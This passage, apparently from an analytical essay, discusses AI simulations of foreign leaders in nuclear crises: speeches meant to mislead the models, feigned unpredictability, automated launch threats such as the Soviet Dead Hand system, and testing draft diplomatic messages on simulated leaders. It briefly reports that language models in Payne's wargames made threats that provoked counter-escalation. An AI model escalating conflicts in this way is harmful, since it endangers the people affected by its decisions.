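Misleading a simulation through speeches would be harder than it sounds, because the leader's own generals, allies and voters hear them too. If he sounds mild to lull a foreign government, his allies may start looking for another protector, and if he sounds fierce, he may later have to explain why he did nothing. He also doesn't know which sources the simulation uses or how its builders weigh them, so in trying to look too tough to challenge, he might look as though he is about to attack. An intelligence service has some protection against misleading statements if it compares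 what leaders say with what their governments do, as the CIA did with Ethiopia's budget in 1973.

Leaders could also say less in public and do more of their real bargaining in private, which would make the public record a worse guide to them. A simulation built from public sources in 1962 would have missed Robert Kennedy's private concession on the missiles in Turkey. Governments that rely on software would lose more from this shift than those with good ambassadors.

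Each of these responses seems plausible, but the arguments for them are theoretical. Testing them would mean comparing leaders' speeches before and after they learned they were being modelled, and governments don't announce when they start modelling a leader. Moscow presumably knows that Western researchers count its red lines, but a change in its wording since 2022 could just as well be a response to the war.

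### Unpredictability as a strategy

A leader may also try to make himself impossible to simulate. Schelling pointed out that appearing irrational can be a rational strategy. Other countries might believe a leader who threatens to start a war that would destroy his own country if they think he is mad, but not if they think he is sane. Reiter's examples of leaders who cultivated an image of madness include Donald Trump, Kim Jong Un, and Richard Nixon in his negotiations with North Vietnam.

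Reiter doubts that feigning madness works. He argues that Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all failed when they tried it, and that other governments usually dismiss the act. But the act can at least create doubt. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence officers debated whether Putin was mad or only pretending. A simulation might make pretending harder, because it draws on statements from a leader's whole career and one wild month counts for little among them. It might make pretending easier if the builder gave extra weight to recent speeches.

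Suppose a leader manages to seem unpredictable, and the rival's simulation gives such scattered answers that officials put the chance of a fight at 50 per cent when it is really 10. In the first example, the rival stops pressing him, which is what he wanted. In the second example, the scattered answers raise the rival's estimate from 40 to 65 per cent, and the rival attacks. Unpredictability protects a leader from an opportunistic rival but endangers him if the rival is afraid, and he may not know which kind he faces.

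Even an opportunist needs to know that restraint will leave it better off. If the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a fight whatever it does, holding back is worth -15 on average and pressing is worth -10. Pressing is better because it wins something when the leader yields. A deterrent threat works only alongside a credible promise not to attack a rival who complies, and a leader who seems capable of anything has trouble making that promise believable.

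Experiments on vague threats offer some evidence about unpredictable signals, though vagueness is only one form of unpredictability. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin first warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops, without mentioning nuclear weapons. After that warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored him. After an explicit nuclear threat, 56 per cent thought so, and support for defending Estonia with missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The explicit threat also increased fear of Russia and support for higher defence spending, so it would have harmed Russia in the long run.

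Everyone in that study read the vague version first, which may have made the second version look like an escalation. Among 117 members of the British Parliament, the average estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon rose only from about 34 to 39 per cent. Putin's real threats over Ukraine have been mostly ambiguous but not harmless. Schwartz and Horowitz cite reporting that American intelligence at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russian lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

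### Threats that a machine would carry out

If a rival's simulation predicts that a leader will back down, the leader has a reason to take the decision out of his own hands. The most extreme way to tie his hands is to have a computer launch the missiles, so that a prediction of his own behaviour no longer matters. The nearest real example is the Soviet system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, which used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected any and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision.

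*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether automation makes a threat more believable. In the same Estonian scenario, some participants read that Putin himself would decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, while others read that Russian AI would launch one automatically if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The table shows the effect of automating the threat, compared with an equally explicit threat that left the decision to Putin.

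| Participants | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing it | Expected chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024, softer wording | Higher | No reliable difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | About 39 per cent either way | 9 points lower | No reliable difference |

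Oddly, the politicians were less willing to test the automated threat, even though they didn't think it was any more likely to end in nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that politicians might find it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down from a machine than from a person.

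The experiments probably overstate what a real leader would gain. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis that would be the hardest part to prove, and a government might suspect the system was a bluff. The politicians also read both versions, which drew their attention to the one difference between them.

Leaders also have strong reasons not to build such a system. Reiter argues that states don't give computers the ability to start a war because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. To show they are serious, they prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to change their minds. Horowitz agrees that leaders want to keep control of escalation. This conflicts with Fearon's model, in which leaders do better on average by tying their hands. But the model doesn't account for the value of flexibility in the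 way Reiter thinks leaders do, and he reads the record since 1945 as supporting his view. If he is right, a simulated leader who always looks for a way out will often be realistic.

No participant in these experiments consulted a simulation of Putin, so the experiments show how people react to a machine that makes threats, but not how they would react to one that interprets threats. In Payne's games, language models both made and interpreted threats, and the threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. But those games included no human leaders who could notice that a model was interpreting their behaviour and adapt.

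### Trying out a message before sending it

A government can also use a simulation to check its own messages before sending them. Officials could show a draft warning to a simulated recipient and ask what he takes it to mean, what he thinks will happen if he refuses, and whether he can see a way to comply without humiliation. Thompson relied on his memory of Khrushchev to make this kind of judgement on 27 October 1962, when he told Kennedy that Khrushchev needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba.

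Zatsepina distinguishes three kinds of escalation. It is deliberate when a government means to cross a line, accidental when it results from a malfunction or is otherwise unplanned, and inadvertent when a government acts on purpose without realising the other side will see the act as escalation. Testing messages could help with inadvertent escalation. Officials could describe a planned military exercise to a simulated Russian president and ask which parts seem alarming. They could also translate a message into Russian before testing it, because a word that is harmless in one language may sound threatening in the other.

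Testing draft messages on a simulated leader requires much less accuracy than forecasting the real leader's actions. Suppose the simulated leader objects to ten drafts and nine of the objections are mistaken. Officials lose a few hours rewriting nine harmless messages, but they also remove one threat they never meant to make. If they used the same simulation to decide whether the rival was about to attack, and nine out of ten warnings were false, a false warning could start a war. When testing drafts, even an invented grievance may be useful if it prompts someone to ask the ambassador whether the rival would really object.

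Testing a message on a simulated leader can still mislead officials. If the simulation shows no adverse reaction, they may take that as approval and skip the call to the embassy, but a simulation built on their own government's assumptions will miss the same offences they would. If they try thirty versions and send the one that gets the best response from the simulated Xi, they will partly be choosing the version that best suits the quirks of the software. They would do better to use the simulation to discard bad drafts and let people who know Xi choose among the rest.

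Reassurance is harder, because an aggressor will also say that he means no harm. A peaceful government has to do something an aggressor would not want to do, such as withdrawing forces needed for an attack. A simulation could suggest which concession the rival would value, and officials could weigh that against what they would give up. If the rival suspects that software helped word a message, he will probably discount it. But he can see whether the forces have gone, so a concession like this still reassures him when both sides know that the other is using simulations.

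Zatsepina also reports a proposal to use simulations to train leaders and their staff for crisis decisions. Her general objection to stabilising uses of AI is that nuclear rivals lack the necessary trust. This is a strong objection to shared warning systems but a weak one to testing messages, because a government can check alone and in secret whether its draft sounds like an ultimatum. Whether simulated leaders are good at spotting such drafts is an open question, but researchers could test this fairly easily by giving a simulation old diplomatic notes and comparing its objections with the reaction each note actually caused. The notes would have to be obscure, so that the model had not already read about the reactions.

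### What decides which effect wins

The advantage of striking first matters most. In the second example, a first strike costs 60 and waiting for an attack costs 100. If protected missiles would survive to retaliate, raising the cost of striking first to 90, governments would strike only when they put the chance of attack above 90 per cent. Each government's first guess at the rival's estimate is at most 70 per cent, so the chain of fear never begins, however bad the simulations are. Horowitz similarly thinks the effect of military AI in general on stability depends fundamentally on whether each side is confident it could retaliate after a first strike, and that confident governments will take fewer dangerous risks with the technology. He also says there is too little evidence yet for an empirical verdict.

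Better information makes war less likely only if the war would have come from a mistake. Accurate knowledge can also invite a challenge, depending on the motives of the government using the simulation. If a simulation correctly put the chance of a fight at 15 per cent, the government in the first example would press, because doing so would gain it 4 on average. The rival would be worse off, and about one case in seven would end in a fight.

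Trust in the software may change over time. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first overestimate a new technology and may later underestimate it. In the first phase, officials would rely on a simulation even if it underestimated a rival's resolve, and the rival would have to take greater risks to correct them. In the second, they might ignore a simulation that had correctly classified a peace offer as sincere.

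The danger in the second example came from each side's uncertainty about what the other believed, and governments could remove some of that uncertainty by telling each other how they use these tools. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, based on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. Governments could use talks on a similar agreement to tell each other that no simulated leader feeds into their warning centres. But software is easier to hide than a warship, so neither side could check that the other was telling the truth.
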